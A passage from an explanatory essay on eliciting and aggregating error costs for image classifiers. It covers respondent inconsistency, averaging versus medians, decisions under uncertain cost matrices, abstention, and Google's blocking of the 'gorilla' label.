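A designer could measure the effect by asking some respondents whether to add a label and others whether to remove an existing one. It is less clear that the designer should correct for the difference, because many people think insulting someone really is worse than failing to label a photo. If the people in the photos agree, the extra cost belongs in the matrix.

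Some respondents refuse to make any trade-off. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) call the things they won't trade "protected values". In their studies, people who thought an act, such as destroying a natural forest, was wrong whatever the benefits also tended to say that the amount of destruction made no difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) found that people can be outraged at someone for merely considering a trade-off. Their participants read about a hospital director deciding whether to spend a million dollars to save a child's life, and thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child.

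Respondents may also refuse to say how many harmless mistakes are worth one racist insult. Taken literally, a refusal gives the insult an infinite cost. Networks usually give every label at least a tiny probability, so there is always some chance that a photo shows a person, and the service would never use the word "gorilla", even on a clear photo of a gorilla. Google's ban on the label had the same result. If a few more errors had infinite costs, a service that must always print a label could have no acceptable choice.

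Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that people often dropped their refusal when asked to think of exceptions, or when the harm was small and unlikely. A designer could therefore ask whether the respondent would still object if only one in a million photos labelled "gorilla" showed a person. A respondent who accepts that rate has a limit that the decision rule can use. If the respondent still refuses, recording a rule against the label is more honest than inventing a large number for them.

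### Mistakes that people notice

When respondents judge a whole classifier, their answers depend on which mistakes they notice. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed people 30 labelled sentences shoppers had written about a laptop or jacket they wanted, and asked whether they thought each label was correct. Ten sentences were easy to classify ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), ten were difficult, and ten were almost impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

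The researchers invented four classifiers. Three made eight mistakes each, for an accuracy of 73 percent, and differed only in which sentences they got wrong. The fourth made no mistakes. Each classifier had a separate group of 45 participants, who estimated at the end how many of its labels had been correct.

| Where the mistakes were | Actual accuracy | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| easy sentences | 73% | 66% |
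| difficult sentences | 73% | 73% |
| impossible sentences | 73% | 78% |
| no mistakes | 100% | 82% |

People thought even the perfect classifier made mistakes, so it is a useful baseline. Compared with it, eight mistakes on easy sentences lowered perceived accuracy by 16 percentage points, about four times as much as eight mistakes on impossible sentences, which lowered it by 4. One reason is that people tended to accept a label when they were unsure. They agreed with 67 percent of the labels on the impossible sentences even when only two of the ten were right.

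Papenmeier and colleagues varied how hard the sentences were, not how much harm a mistake would do, so the factor of four isn't a cost ratio, though it could easily affect one. If users choose between two versions of the photo service, they will probably prefer the one whose mistakes are harder to spot. A blurred photo of medicine labelled "sweets" might not bother them because they can't tell that the label is wrong, which is when the label is dangerous. Showing respondents the true label next to each mistake would avoid this, though the researchers didn't test it.

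### Whether there is a true cost to find

Researchers disagree about what corrections for these biases are trying to recover. One view is that people have stable preferences that questions measure badly. The economist Charles Plott argues that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback, so we should expect strange answers to unfamiliar questions. Slovic has defended the other view, that people often have no number in mind until someone asks for one. They then construct it from whatever the question makes prominent, so a different question produces a different number.

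Lipman and colleagues provide some of the better evidence for stable preferences. They measured people's biases separately and then found that two methods agreed, which would be surprising if each method had produced its own answer. But agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right, and in the 2005 study many differences remained after the standard correction. There is also some doubt about what the corrections remove. People show much the same apparent probability weighting and loss aversion when they value risk-free sums of money described in an equally complicated way. Some of the effect may therefore come from the difficulty of the calculation, so a simpler question could work better than a correction formula.

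Preference reversals support the other view, since they persisted when real money was at stake, when questions were repeated and when people were reminded of their earlier answers. Ariely and colleagues also give a reason not to trust consistent answers. Their students' offers depended heavily on an irrelevant number, but nearly all the students still offered more for the cordless keyboard than for a cordless trackball. They knew which product they valued more without having a firm idea of what either was worth. A respondent could likewise give consistent answers about photo errors, even if a different first question would have made all of those answers ten times higher.

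The second view seems closer to the truth for error costs. Most people probably know before anyone asks that "gorilla" is a worse label for a person than "statue", but few can have a settled opinion on whether it is 11 times worse or 100 times worse.

If preferences are stable, the designer should ask in several formats, correct each answer for its known bias and combine the results. In the worked example, that means using a ratio of 11 and printing the label. If people construct the ratio when they answer, 11 and 100 both result from how the question was asked, and their average is no better justified than either. The choice of format then partly determines how many people get insulted, so the designer should be able to defend it. A good format would describe what each error does to the people involved, point out contradictions in respondents' answers and give them time to resolve these.

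The service could also show respondents what their answers lead to. For example, it could tell a respondent that, with a ratio of 11, it will label 1,000 photos like this one "gorilla" and that about 20 of them will show people. It could then ask whether to print the labels or leave all 1,000 photos unlabeled. The answer may also depend on the wording, but it concerns a decision the service has to make.

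## Inconsistent answers and disagreement between people

People's answers vary from day to day and from person to person. Asking the same person several times and averaging the answers can reduce the daily variation. But if two people actually assign different costs to the same error, more questions only make the difference clearer, and the designer has to decide whose costs to use.

### Asking the same person twice

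In a test–retest check, researchers ask the same person the same question on different occasions and count how often the answers match. Some of the most thorough checks use the moral choice of which of two patients should receive a kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, in a varying order that made them harder to recognise.

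The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people. When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, at most 1 percent of answers departed from the person's own usual choice. On the three controversial pairs, 12 to 14 percent did. Only 5 of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time. The smaller study, with 19 people, had one controversial pair, and 10 percent of answers to it departed from the usual choice. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 percent, but its tables show 10 to 14.)

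In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions. Depending on the pair, between 6 and 20 percent of answers differed from the usual choice.

People look more consistent when we count how often they depart from their most common answer than when we compare pairs of their answers. Someone who picks patient A in 86 percent of sessions departs from that answer in 14 percent of them, but will give different answers in two randomly chosen sessions 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

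People who compare the outputs of language models seem no more consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. This rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better". If every change was a switch to the other response, and each answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, that chance was 20 percent, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This estimate is rough because only ten people took part.

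Carelessness doesn't explain much of this. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice, and participants changed it less than 2 percent of the time. Participants also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair. Departures were most common when a person's other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. This is the near-tie problem again, which Boerstler and colleagues see as a serious challenge for elicitation.

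Some changes in people's answers may be improvements. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about the same kind of choice. One participant first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then started using it as a sign of quality of life. Keswani and colleagues found that some people relied increasingly on a single feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what they believed. The choices look the same in both cases, so a designer has to ask for reasons to know which answer to keep.

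Broad principles appear to last longer. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92 percent of 530 people agreed that instructions they had written for an AI system about 22 months earlier still represented their preferences. However, they could see their old instructions when they answered, and people readily accept an answer they are told is theirs. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they missed 91 percent of these swaps. A retest is therefore more useful if it hides the earlier answer.

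### Cycles

A designer can also look for contradictions within one set of answers. The usual sign is a cycle, in which a respondent calls error A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where to put labels on maps, measures this with a coefficient by Kendall and Babington Smith:

**consistency = 1 − (cycles of three observed) / (most cycles of three possible)**

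Five errors form ten pairs, which can contain at most five such cycles. Someone who flips a coin for every pair produces an average of 2.5 cycles and scores about 0.5. The analytic hierarchy process's consistency ratio, described earlier, serves the same purpose.

A good consistency score is weak evidence of stable preferences. Someone who compares three errors in pairs and answers by coin flip will avoid a cycle three-quarters of the time. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that other random ways of choosing also produce mostly consistent answers.

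A cycle in someone's preferences doesn't prove that they are confused. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober describe an adviser who meets a student three times a week. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearest meeting place. As a result, she prefers the alumni center to the library two-thirds of the time, the library to the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop to the alumni center two-thirds of the time. A respondent could also give cyclic answers about photo errors by thinking about insults one day and injuries the next.

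If someone's preferences vary but are consistent at any one moment, their choices must satisfy:

**P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1**

The adviser barely passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to data from many studies of people and animals and found about as many violations as chance would produce.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) disagree in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*. In two datasets of repeated choices between lotteries, people's majority choices formed about 21 and 15 percent of the possible cycles. People tend to choose quickly when they have a clear preference, so cycles caused by noise should include some slow choices. But 54 percent of the cycles in one dataset and 90 percent in the other consisted entirely of fast choices. In a typical cycle, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for slightly better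 odds, then gave up all of the improvement in odds for a much bigger prize.

When a designer estimates error costs through a long chain of comparisons, they should also ask people to compare the first and last errors directly, because even a careful respondent's direct answer may not match the product of the ratios along the chain.

### The price of a reliable answer

The usual remedy for noise is to repeat the question and take the majority answer. Suppose each answer has an independent 25 percent chance of being wrong, slightly more than the 20 percent calculated above. With n repeats, an odd number, the chance that the majority is wrong is:

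**sum over k from (n+1)/2 to n of [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × 0.25^k × 0.75^(n−k)**

| Repeats | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 9 | 4.9% |
| 19 | 0.9% |

So it takes 19 repeats to bring the error below 1 percent. For 1,000 labels, the full version of metric elicitation would need 1.2 billion questions instead of about 64 million. Even at ten seconds each, which is impossibly fast, they would take 3.4 million hours, or $51 million in wages at $15 an hour. Asking people how many of one error are as bad as one of another would take 76 million choices instead of 4 million and cost about $3.2 million. With this method, the 999 errors on photos of people would take 211 hours instead of 11.

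Taking the majority answer would still leave some mistakes. Each cost in the trade-off method depends on about four answers, so if 0.9 percent of the majority answers are wrong, about 3.5 percent of the costs, or 35,000 of the 999,000, will be affected.

Stopping early reduces the number of repeats needed. If the designer repeats each question only until one answer has been given four more times than the other, the final answer is wrong 1.2 percent of the time and takes about 8 repeats on average. With a fixed number of repeats, the designer would need 17 to be as accurate.

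The error rate also varies between questions. When answers are wrong 10 percent of the time, 5 repeats are enough to bring the error rate below 1 percent, but when they are wrong 40 percent of the time, it takes about 130. The harder questions are mostly near-ties, where a mistake usually moves the estimated cost by only one step, so the designer can often leave them unresolved.

All these figures assume that the repeats are independent, which is unlikely when they come from one person. Suppose a respondent gets 25 of 100 questions wrong, 15 because of misunderstandings that would produce the same mistake every time and 10 at random. Nineteen repeats will remove nearly all the random mistakes, but the error rate will only fall to about 15 percent. Someone who doesn't know that "gorilla" is a racist insult will give the same answer 19 times and pass every test–retest check. People may also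 remember their earlier answers and repeat them. Spacing the questions over several days and changing their order makes this less likely but doesn't correct misunderstandings.

Another option is to drop the inconsistent respondents, but this can shift the result in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues studied two collections of ratings used in language model alignment research in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In one, a person had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the other, people rated how harmful various requests were. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests.

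The scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a designer who drops inconsistent respondents may also drop the more permissive ones.

### Telling noise from disagreement

When two people give different answers, it's hard to know whether they disagree or one of them made a mistake. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time. They would agree about that often if they had identical views but each made random mistakes on 17 percent of the pairs, or if they made no mistakes but disagreed about 29 percent of the pairs. The designer can separate these explanations only by asking the same experts to judge the same pairs again.

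People may also agree more about which option is better than about whether the difference matters. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63 percent of their disagreements were between someone who called the pair a tie and someone who preferred one answer.

Others may hold the same values but understand the question differently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. When asked how "bad" a wrong photo label is, one respondent might think of the person in the picture and another of the company's reputation. Each could give the same answers every time, so a retest wouldn't reveal the difference, but an interview could.

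### What 837 people wanted from a hiring system

Some disagreement is surely real. In the earlier study of a cancer test, for example, ten people's cost ratios ranged from 1.8 to 31. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, looked for patterns in such disagreement. They recruited 1,100 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 837 after removing incomplete, contradictory and inattentive responses.

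Each person made 20 choices between two imaginary AI models that predicted which job applicants would be hired. A table showed ten applicants, each Black or White and with high or low expertise, with the actual outcome and each model's prediction. The models' predictions differed for only two applicants. From the choices, Yokota and Nakao estimated how much weight each person gave to seven measures, four of accuracy and three of fairness. They then used a standard algorithm to sort people with similar weights into five clusters.

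| Cluster | People | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | favoured specificity (spotting applicants who weren't hired) over precision |
| B | 368 | favoured precision (being right when predicting a hire) over specificity |
| C | 41 | wanted qualified applicants, and hired applicants of both races, recognised |
| D | 29 | gave low weight to most measures, including two of the fairness measures |
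| E | 22 | wanted similar rates of positive predictions for Black and White applicants |

The people in clusters A and B, 89 percent of the total, showed no particular interest in fairness. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging everyone's weights could therefore sideline the minority who did care about it. Averaging would also partly cancel the opposite preferences of A and B, and the compromise might suit neither group.

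The clusters are less reliable than the sample size suggests. Twenty choices are very few for estimating seven weights, especially when several of the measures rise and fall together. Hundreds of people are unlikely to want lower precision, so some of the contrast between A and B may be an artefact of the estimation. Repeated choices would have shown how much of the difference was noise, but Yokota and Nakao didn't ask for any. The sample was also unusual, since 89 percent of participants were White and 95 percent said they had experience developing machine learning models.

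### Averages, medians and votes

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each tell the photo service what two errors cost. As before, leaving a photo unlabelled costs 0.5. Ben accidentally types three extra zeros in one answer. Cara is Black and knows what it is like to be called a gorilla, while Ann and Ben see the label as a silly mistake.

| Error on a photo of a person | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average | Median |
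|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "statue" | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 334 | 1 |
| "gorilla" | 2 | 3 | 1,000 | 335 | 3 |

With the average, Ben's typing error makes the service withhold "statue" whenever the chance of a person is above 0.15 percent. The median ignores the typing error, but it also ignores Cara's extreme answer. If the network rates a photo 96 percent gorilla and 4 percent person, "gorilla" has an expected cost of 0.12 under the median, and the service prints it. Ben's and Cara's rows look almost the same, so no formula can separate the slip from the serious harm using the numbers alone, and somebody has to ask them why they answered as they did.

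The argument for averaging people's cost matrices is that expected cost is a weighted sum of the entries, so the label with the lowest expected cost under the averaged matrix also has the lowest average expected cost across the respondents. If the answers are accurate and on a common scale, averaging minimises total expected harm, which using the median does not guarantee.

Voting doesn't need a common scale. Each respondent's matrix determines which label they vote for, and the majority wins. But a vote doesn't account for how much people care, so Ann and Ben would outvote Cara. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, like the adviser's cycle over three days. Suppose Ann ranks the options for a photo as unlabelled, "person", "dog"; Ben ranks them "person", "dog", unlabelled; and Cara ranks them "dog", unlabelled, "person". Two of the three prefer unlabelled to "person", two prefer "person"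 to "dog", and two prefer "dog" to unlabelled.

Close votes are also unreliable when individuals answer inconsistently. In one of Boerstler's controversial pairs, 52.9 percent of answers favoured the first patient, but about 14 percent of answers differed from the person's usual choice.

The service could instead keep a separate matrix for each group. That works well when the person who chooses the matrix is also the one affected by the errors, as when users adjust the labels in their own albums. It works less well for insulting labels, because a user's choice also affects friends and strangers in the photos. Matching the matrix to the person in the picture would mean sorting people by race, which the first section gave reasons to avoid.

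A compromise is to take the median within each group of respondents and then use the highest group median for every photo. One typing error would rarely matter, and a serious harm to a minority would still count. The service would leave more photos unlabelled, and any group the designer recognised could in effect veto a label. The medians would also be unreliable for groups as small as Yokota and Nakao's cluster E, which had 22 people.

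### Putting people on one scale

One person's choices don't depend on the unit of their costs, as explained earlier, but an average across people does. Ann's answers make the "gorilla" error 4 times as bad as an unlabelled photo, and Cara's make it 2,000 times as bad. The designer could give every respondent the same cost for an unlabelled photo, or the same cost for the "gorilla" error:

| What everyone shares | Ann | Cara | Ratio after averaging |
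|---|---|---|---|
| unlabelled photo costs 1 | "gorilla" costs 4 | "gorilla" costs 2,000 | 1,002 |
| "gorilla" costs 100 | unlabelled costs 25 | unlabelled costs 0.05 | 8 |

For the photo with a 4 percent chance of showing a person, the system withholds the label if the ratio is 1,002 and prints it if the ratio is 8. The two women's answers are the same in both cases, so the designer has to choose a scale before combining them and be able to defend that choice.

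Each way of fixing the scale assumes that something is equally bad for everyone. Using the unlabelled photo as the unit assumes that a missing label bothers everyone equally. Using money assumes that a dollar means as much to a rich respondent as to a poor one. Yokota and Nakao divided each person's weights by that person's largest one, which treats everybody's main concern as equally important.

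The geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios and takes the nth root, doesn't depend on the unit. It gives Ann and Cara a combined ratio of 89 either way. But it too can give a minority's answers little weight. If seven people in eight give the "gorilla" error a cost of 3 and the eighth gives it 1,000, the geometric mean is about 6, against an ordinary average of 128. At a cost of 6, the service would print the label on the photo that has a 4 percent chance of showing a person.

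### Whose costs should count

Users have an obvious claim to be consulted, because the service exists for them and they lose out when it withholds a label. But most of them will never be the target of the worst insults. Boerstler and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own participants, who had nothing at stake. A respondent who finds two patients equally deserving may not care which one gets the kidney, even though the choice matters to both patients.

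The people in the photos are the ones insulted, which is a strong reason to give their answers about that harm the most weight. But they are hard to reach, because many never signed up for the service. They also have little reason to consider the harm from missing labels, so the service might label very little if the designer asked only them.

Experts know things that others don't, such as which pills are dangerous or which words have a history as slurs. Hiranandani suggests that a doctor could supply the costs for a cancer test, and perhaps a group of ethicists the costs for a fairness problem. But an expert can know what an error leads to without knowing how much the people affected mind. Experts may also judge differently from the public. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 64 percent of response pairs, while annotators from the general public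 agreed with it on 44 percent. A designer who checks a language model's proposed costs only against experts could overestimate how well those costs match the public's.

The developer is responsible for the service's output and can act quickly, as Google did when it removed the gorilla label. But errors can also harm the developer, for example through bad publicity, and that harm depends on whose complaints reach the news. An insult to a small group with little access to the press might do the company almost no harm.

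If the developer scores errors on several kinds of harm, as described earlier, experts can judge each error's consequences, the people who might be insulted can say how bad the insults are, and users can say how much they mind a missing label. The developer still has to decide which groups to ask and how to put their answers on one scale. If it publishes those decisions and lists the labels that would change under another group's error costs, outsiders can at least see whose answers determined the labels.

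## Deciding with an uncertain cost matrix

Even if the designer chooses the questions well, many of the photo service's 999,000 error costs will remain guesses, and the service still has to decide what to print. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, would have it leave some images unlabelled when it is unsure of its error costs. The expected-cost rule supports this only in some cases, because uncertainty about a cost doesn't always affect the decision.

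### Only the average cost matters

Suppose the network assigns a photo a 98 percent probability of showing a gorilla and a 2 percent probability of showing a person. A correct label costs nothing, and leaving the photo unlabelled costs 1, changed from the earlier 0.5 to simplify the arithmetic. If calling a person a gorilla costs 10, printing "gorilla" has an expected cost of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, which is less than 1, so the service should print it.

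Now suppose the cost is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000. The service has to average over what the photo shows and also over what the error costs:

**0.02 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 0.02 × 505 = 10.1**

That is far more than 1, so the service should leave the photo unlabelled. It should do the same if the error were certain to cost 505. In general, the expected cost of label i is the sum over j of P(j|x) times the mean of C(i,j), so the spread of possible costs around the mean doesn't affect it.

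The service should print the label on this photo as long as the mean cost is below 50. If the cost is equally likely to be 10 or 80, the mean is 45 and printing has an expected cost of 0.9. The service should therefore print the label, even though printing would be the wrong choice if the cost were 80.

Uncertainty therefore leads to refusal when it is lopsided, as it often is for error costs. An error that is probably harmless could turn out thousands of times worse than expected, but not much better. If the cost is either 10 or 1,000, a chance of just over 4 percent of the higher cost raises the mean above 50.

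The same thing happens with costs that nobody has asked about. Suppose a designer believes that 50 of the 999 errors on photos of people cost 1,000 and the rest cost 1, but doesn't know which are which. Each error then has a mean cost of 51, so the service will withhold any label, "statue" as well as "gorilla", if the photo has more than about a 2 percent chance of showing a person. Asking about all 999 errors would let the service stop withholding the 949 harmless labels in such cases. Here the rule does roughly what Russell wants without any instruction to be careful.

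### What an answer is worth

In the earlier photo example, the error costs either 10 or 1,000. If the service can learn the true cost before deciding, half the time the cost will be 10, and the service will print the label at an expected cost of 0.2. The other half, it will be 1,000, and the service will leave the photo unlabelled at a cost of 1. The average is 0.6, compared with 1 if the service has to decide without asking, so learning the true cost is worth 0.4 for this photo and the same for each similar one.

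Being able to ask about costs can also justify withholding a label that the service would otherwise print. With possible costs of 10 and 80, printing immediately costs 0.9 on average, while learning the cost first lowers the average to 0.6. If waiting a day for the label costs users 0.1, the total is 0.7, still less than 0.9. Printing the label during the wait would lose this benefit, because people who saw an insulting label would remember it even after the service deleted it.

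If nobody is available to answer, the service should print the label immediately. Being able to ask someone is therefore the strongest support for Russell's suggestion.

### Which average to use

Averaging costs requires a fixed unit. Boutilier (2003) warns that decisions based on an average over possible utility functions are sensitive to how someone represents those functions. The example shows how serious this can be. The two possibilities are that the insult is 10 times or 1,000 times as bad as an unlabelled photo, and the designer can express them in either of two ways:

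| What both possibilities share | Mean cost of an unlabelled photo | Expected cost of printing "gorilla" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| an unlabelled photo costs 1 | 1 | 10.1 | leave unlabelled |
| the insult costs 1,000 | 50.5 | 20 | print "gorilla" |

Averaging Ann's and Cara's answers in the previous section raised the same problem, although here there may be only one respondent. The first row is the more sensible choice if the designer is unsure how bad the insult is, since everyone knows roughly how annoying a missing label is.

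The average cost should also be taken over the people the system mislabels, rather than everyone in users' photos. Suppose the label "gorilla" costs 1,000 when applied to someone from a group it has historically been used to insult, and 10 when applied to anyone else. If that group makes up 10 percent of the people in users' photos, the mean cost is 109. But if the network was trained on too few pictures of the group, they might make up 60 percent of the people it mistakes for gorillas, and the mean cost of its mistakes would be 604. On a photo with a 0.5 percent chance of showing a person, the service would print the label if it used the first figure and withhold it if it used the second.

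### Planning for the worst case

Some rules do respond to uncertainty itself. The minimax rule picks the option whose worst possible expected cost is lowest, so it needs a list of possible costs but not their probabilities. A variant that came up earlier, minimax regret, looks at how much worse an option could be than the best alternative. For the photo with a 2 percent chance of showing a person, the rules can disagree:

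| Possible costs of the error | Lowest average cost | Minimax cost | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 80 | print | leave unlabelled | print |
| 10 or 1,000 | leave unlabelled | leave unlabelled | leave unlabelled |

In the first row, printing could cost as much as 1.6 and not printing would certainly cost 1, so under minimax cost the service doesn't print. Under minimax regret it prints, because it could lose at most 0.6 by printing but as much as 0.8 by not printing.

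Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, apply minimax cost to a whole classifier with two labels. They start from a list of cost matrices, which might come from experts who disagree or from places where the same error has different consequences. They want the classifier whose highest total cost under any matrix on the list is as low as possible. Their method has four steps:

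1. Delete every matrix in which neither cost is higher than in some other matrix, since it can never be the worst case.
2. For each remaining matrix, find the classifier with the lowest total cost.
3. For each pair of matrices, find the classifier that does best under whichever of the two is worse for it.
4. From all these classifiers, choose the one with the lowest worst-case cost over the full list.

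Considering the matrices singly and in pairs is enough to find the lowest worst-case cost. The best available classifiers form a line, from those that make the fewest errors of one kind to those that make the fewest of the other. Along this line, the total cost under any one matrix falls to a minimum and then rises. The worst-case cost at each point is the highest of these curves. Its lowest point is either at the bottom of a single curve or where a falling curve crosses a rising one, so at most two matrices determine the answer. For a list of 20 matrices, this means solving 20 problems with one matrix each and 190 with a pair.

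Wang and Tang tried this on ten datasets with randomly chosen costs between 0 and 10. On the German loan data from the first section, with 20 matrices, their method had an average cost of 451 on test data, compared with 506 for the best of the 20 single-matrix classifiers. For separating edible from poisonous mushrooms, the figures were 2,040 and 4,269. Trying to satisfy all the matrices at once did worst, at 1,017 on the loan data and 6,114 on the mushrooms, but Wang and Tang think this was because their simple training procedure handled so many trade-offs poorly. In principle, that approach could do as well as theirs.

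The proof covers only two labels, and Wang and Tang leave cases with more labels to future work. With three labels there are six types of error, and the best compromise can then depend on as many as six cost matrices together.

A more basic difficulty is that the most extreme matrix on the list can determine the decision alone. In the previous section, Ben accidentally gave the "statue" error a cost of 1,000. Under minimax cost, his slip would make the service withhold "statue" whenever a photo had more than a 0.1 percent chance of showing a person. If someone wrote higher numbers than everyone else in every cell, step 1 would delete all the other matrices, and only that person's would count. Each matrix could be rescaled so that one chosen error costs 1 in all of them, but Wang and Tang object to an earlier method that did this, because total costs under different matrices are then no longer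 comparable.

### Offering several labels

A service that can't decide between two labels could give both. Set-valued classifiers do this, and the open question is how long a list people will put up with. Lopes de Souza and colleagues, whose elicitation method came up earlier, measure this tolerance with a single number θ between 1 and 3. If a list of n labels includes the right one, its value is:

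**value = (θ + (1 − θ)/n) / n**

A list without the right label is worth 0. The right label alone is worth 1, and a pair that includes it is worth 0.6 if θ is 1.4 and 0.8 if θ is 2.2. At θ = 1, giving more than one label never increases the expected value, and above θ = 3, a pair is worth more than a single label even when that label is certain to be right.

For the network that gave a 70 percent probability to Norfolk terrier and 30 percent to Norwich terrier, answering "Norfolk terrier" alone has an expected value of 0.70. Answering with both breeds is certain to include the right one. That answer is worth 0.60 to a user with a θ of 1.4, who should therefore see only "Norfolk terrier", and 0.80 to a user with a θ of 2.2, who should see both.

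The method finds θ by repeated halving, as described earlier. The first question tests a θ of 2, at which a correct pair is worth 0.75. It compares two classifiers. One always gives a single label and is right 80 percent of the time. The other is more cautious, giving a single correct label 65 percent of the time and a correct pair 20 percent of the time. The two tie when θ is 2, since 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80, so a user who prefers the cautious one must have a θ above 2.

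This works well for terriers, since nobody minds if a photo turns up in searches for both breeds, but it fails for the photo with a 2 percent chance of showing a person. "Gorilla" alone has an expected value of 0.98, so the service would show that label to any user with a θ below 2.92. A user with a higher θ would see "gorilla or person", which is almost as insulting.

The formula depends only on the length of the list, so it measures how people feel about vagueness, not harm. Lopes de Souza and colleagues acknowledge that a user who fears catastrophic errors would have to value different sets separately. They also note that someone with a picture of a car might prefer a list of three vehicles to a list containing "car" and an animal. A set of 1,000 labels has 499,500 possible pairs, before counting larger sets, so a designer who valued sets separately would again need to estimate most of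 the answers.

### Passing hard cases to a person

Many organisations can let a program abstain by sending doubtful cases to a human, and the cost of doing so is fairly easy to measure. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tests this on 47,837 IT help desk tickets, which a program routes to one of eight queues. A correctly routed ticket costs 0, a ticket sorted by a person costs 1, and a wrongly routed ticket costs 5. If the program is right with probability p, routing the ticket has an expected cost of 5(1 − p), so it should route only when p is at least 80 percent.

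Gupta's main classifier is a simple statistical model trained on 33,486 labelled tickets. The study used another 4,784 to choose the confidence level below which a ticket should go to a person, then tested that choice once on the remaining 9,567.

| Policy | Share routed automatically | Share of routed tickets that were correct | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| route everything | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
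| route at 60% confidence or more | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| route at 80% confidence or more | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |

The best threshold was 60 percent, which cut the cost by 38 percent. It is lower than the theoretical 80 percent because the model's confidence scores understated its accuracy. Gupta's results imply that the model was right on about 85 percent of tickets with a confidence between 60 and 70 percent, and on about 73 percent of those between 50 and 60 percent. Routing does become worthwhile at about 80 percent accuracy, but the model reached that accuracy at a confidence of about 60 percent.

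By contrast, the four language models Gupta tested were all overconfident, both with and without examples in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini, when given examples, reported 100 percent confidence on every ticket but was right on 46 percent of them. After Gupta corrected the confidence scores using other tickets, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt sent every ticket to a person. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, routed 19 of 1,000 tickets itself, all correctly.

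The models were small and had only the queue names and at most 24 examples to work from, so stronger models with proper instructions might do much better. The result is still a warning about abstention. If a model is equally confident about everything, adjusting its confidence can show that it is unreliable, but not which of its answers to trust.

Gupta chose the three costs as an illustration rather than eliciting them. Because every wrong queue has the same cost, confidence in the top label is enough to decide. It wouldn't be enough for the photo service, where "90 percent gorilla, 10 percent chimpanzee" and "90 percent gorilla, 10 percent person" have the same top-label confidence but call for different decisions.

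### Google's blocked labels

After the 2015 incident, Google abstained from using the label on any photo, regardless of the network's confidence. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) found the block still in place more than two years later. A report in the AI Incident Database describes the test, which used 40,000 images containing animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking several of these terms. The app did find baboons, gibbons and marmosets, and it found capuchin monkeys as long as the search didn't include the word "monkey".

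Leaving "baboon" searchable was a strange choice, because the word is also an insult when the photo shows a person. By the time The New York Times tested Google's app in 2023, it no longer found baboons either, and lemurs were the only primates it could find. Apple's app behaved the same way, returning a result for "gorilla" only when the word itself appeared in a picture, such as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

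The technology seems able to recognise gorillas despite the block. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a related product that identifies objects in pictures, it didn't name the animal but displayed photos of other gorillas. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher, speculated that both companies could by then tell primates from people but didn't want to risk their reputations by relying on that ability.

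No comparable test seems to have appeared since, so it is unclear whether the block still exists. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints that the app's newer, Gemini-based search struggles to find things like a monkey at the zoo. The cause could be a remnant of the block or just a poor search tool.

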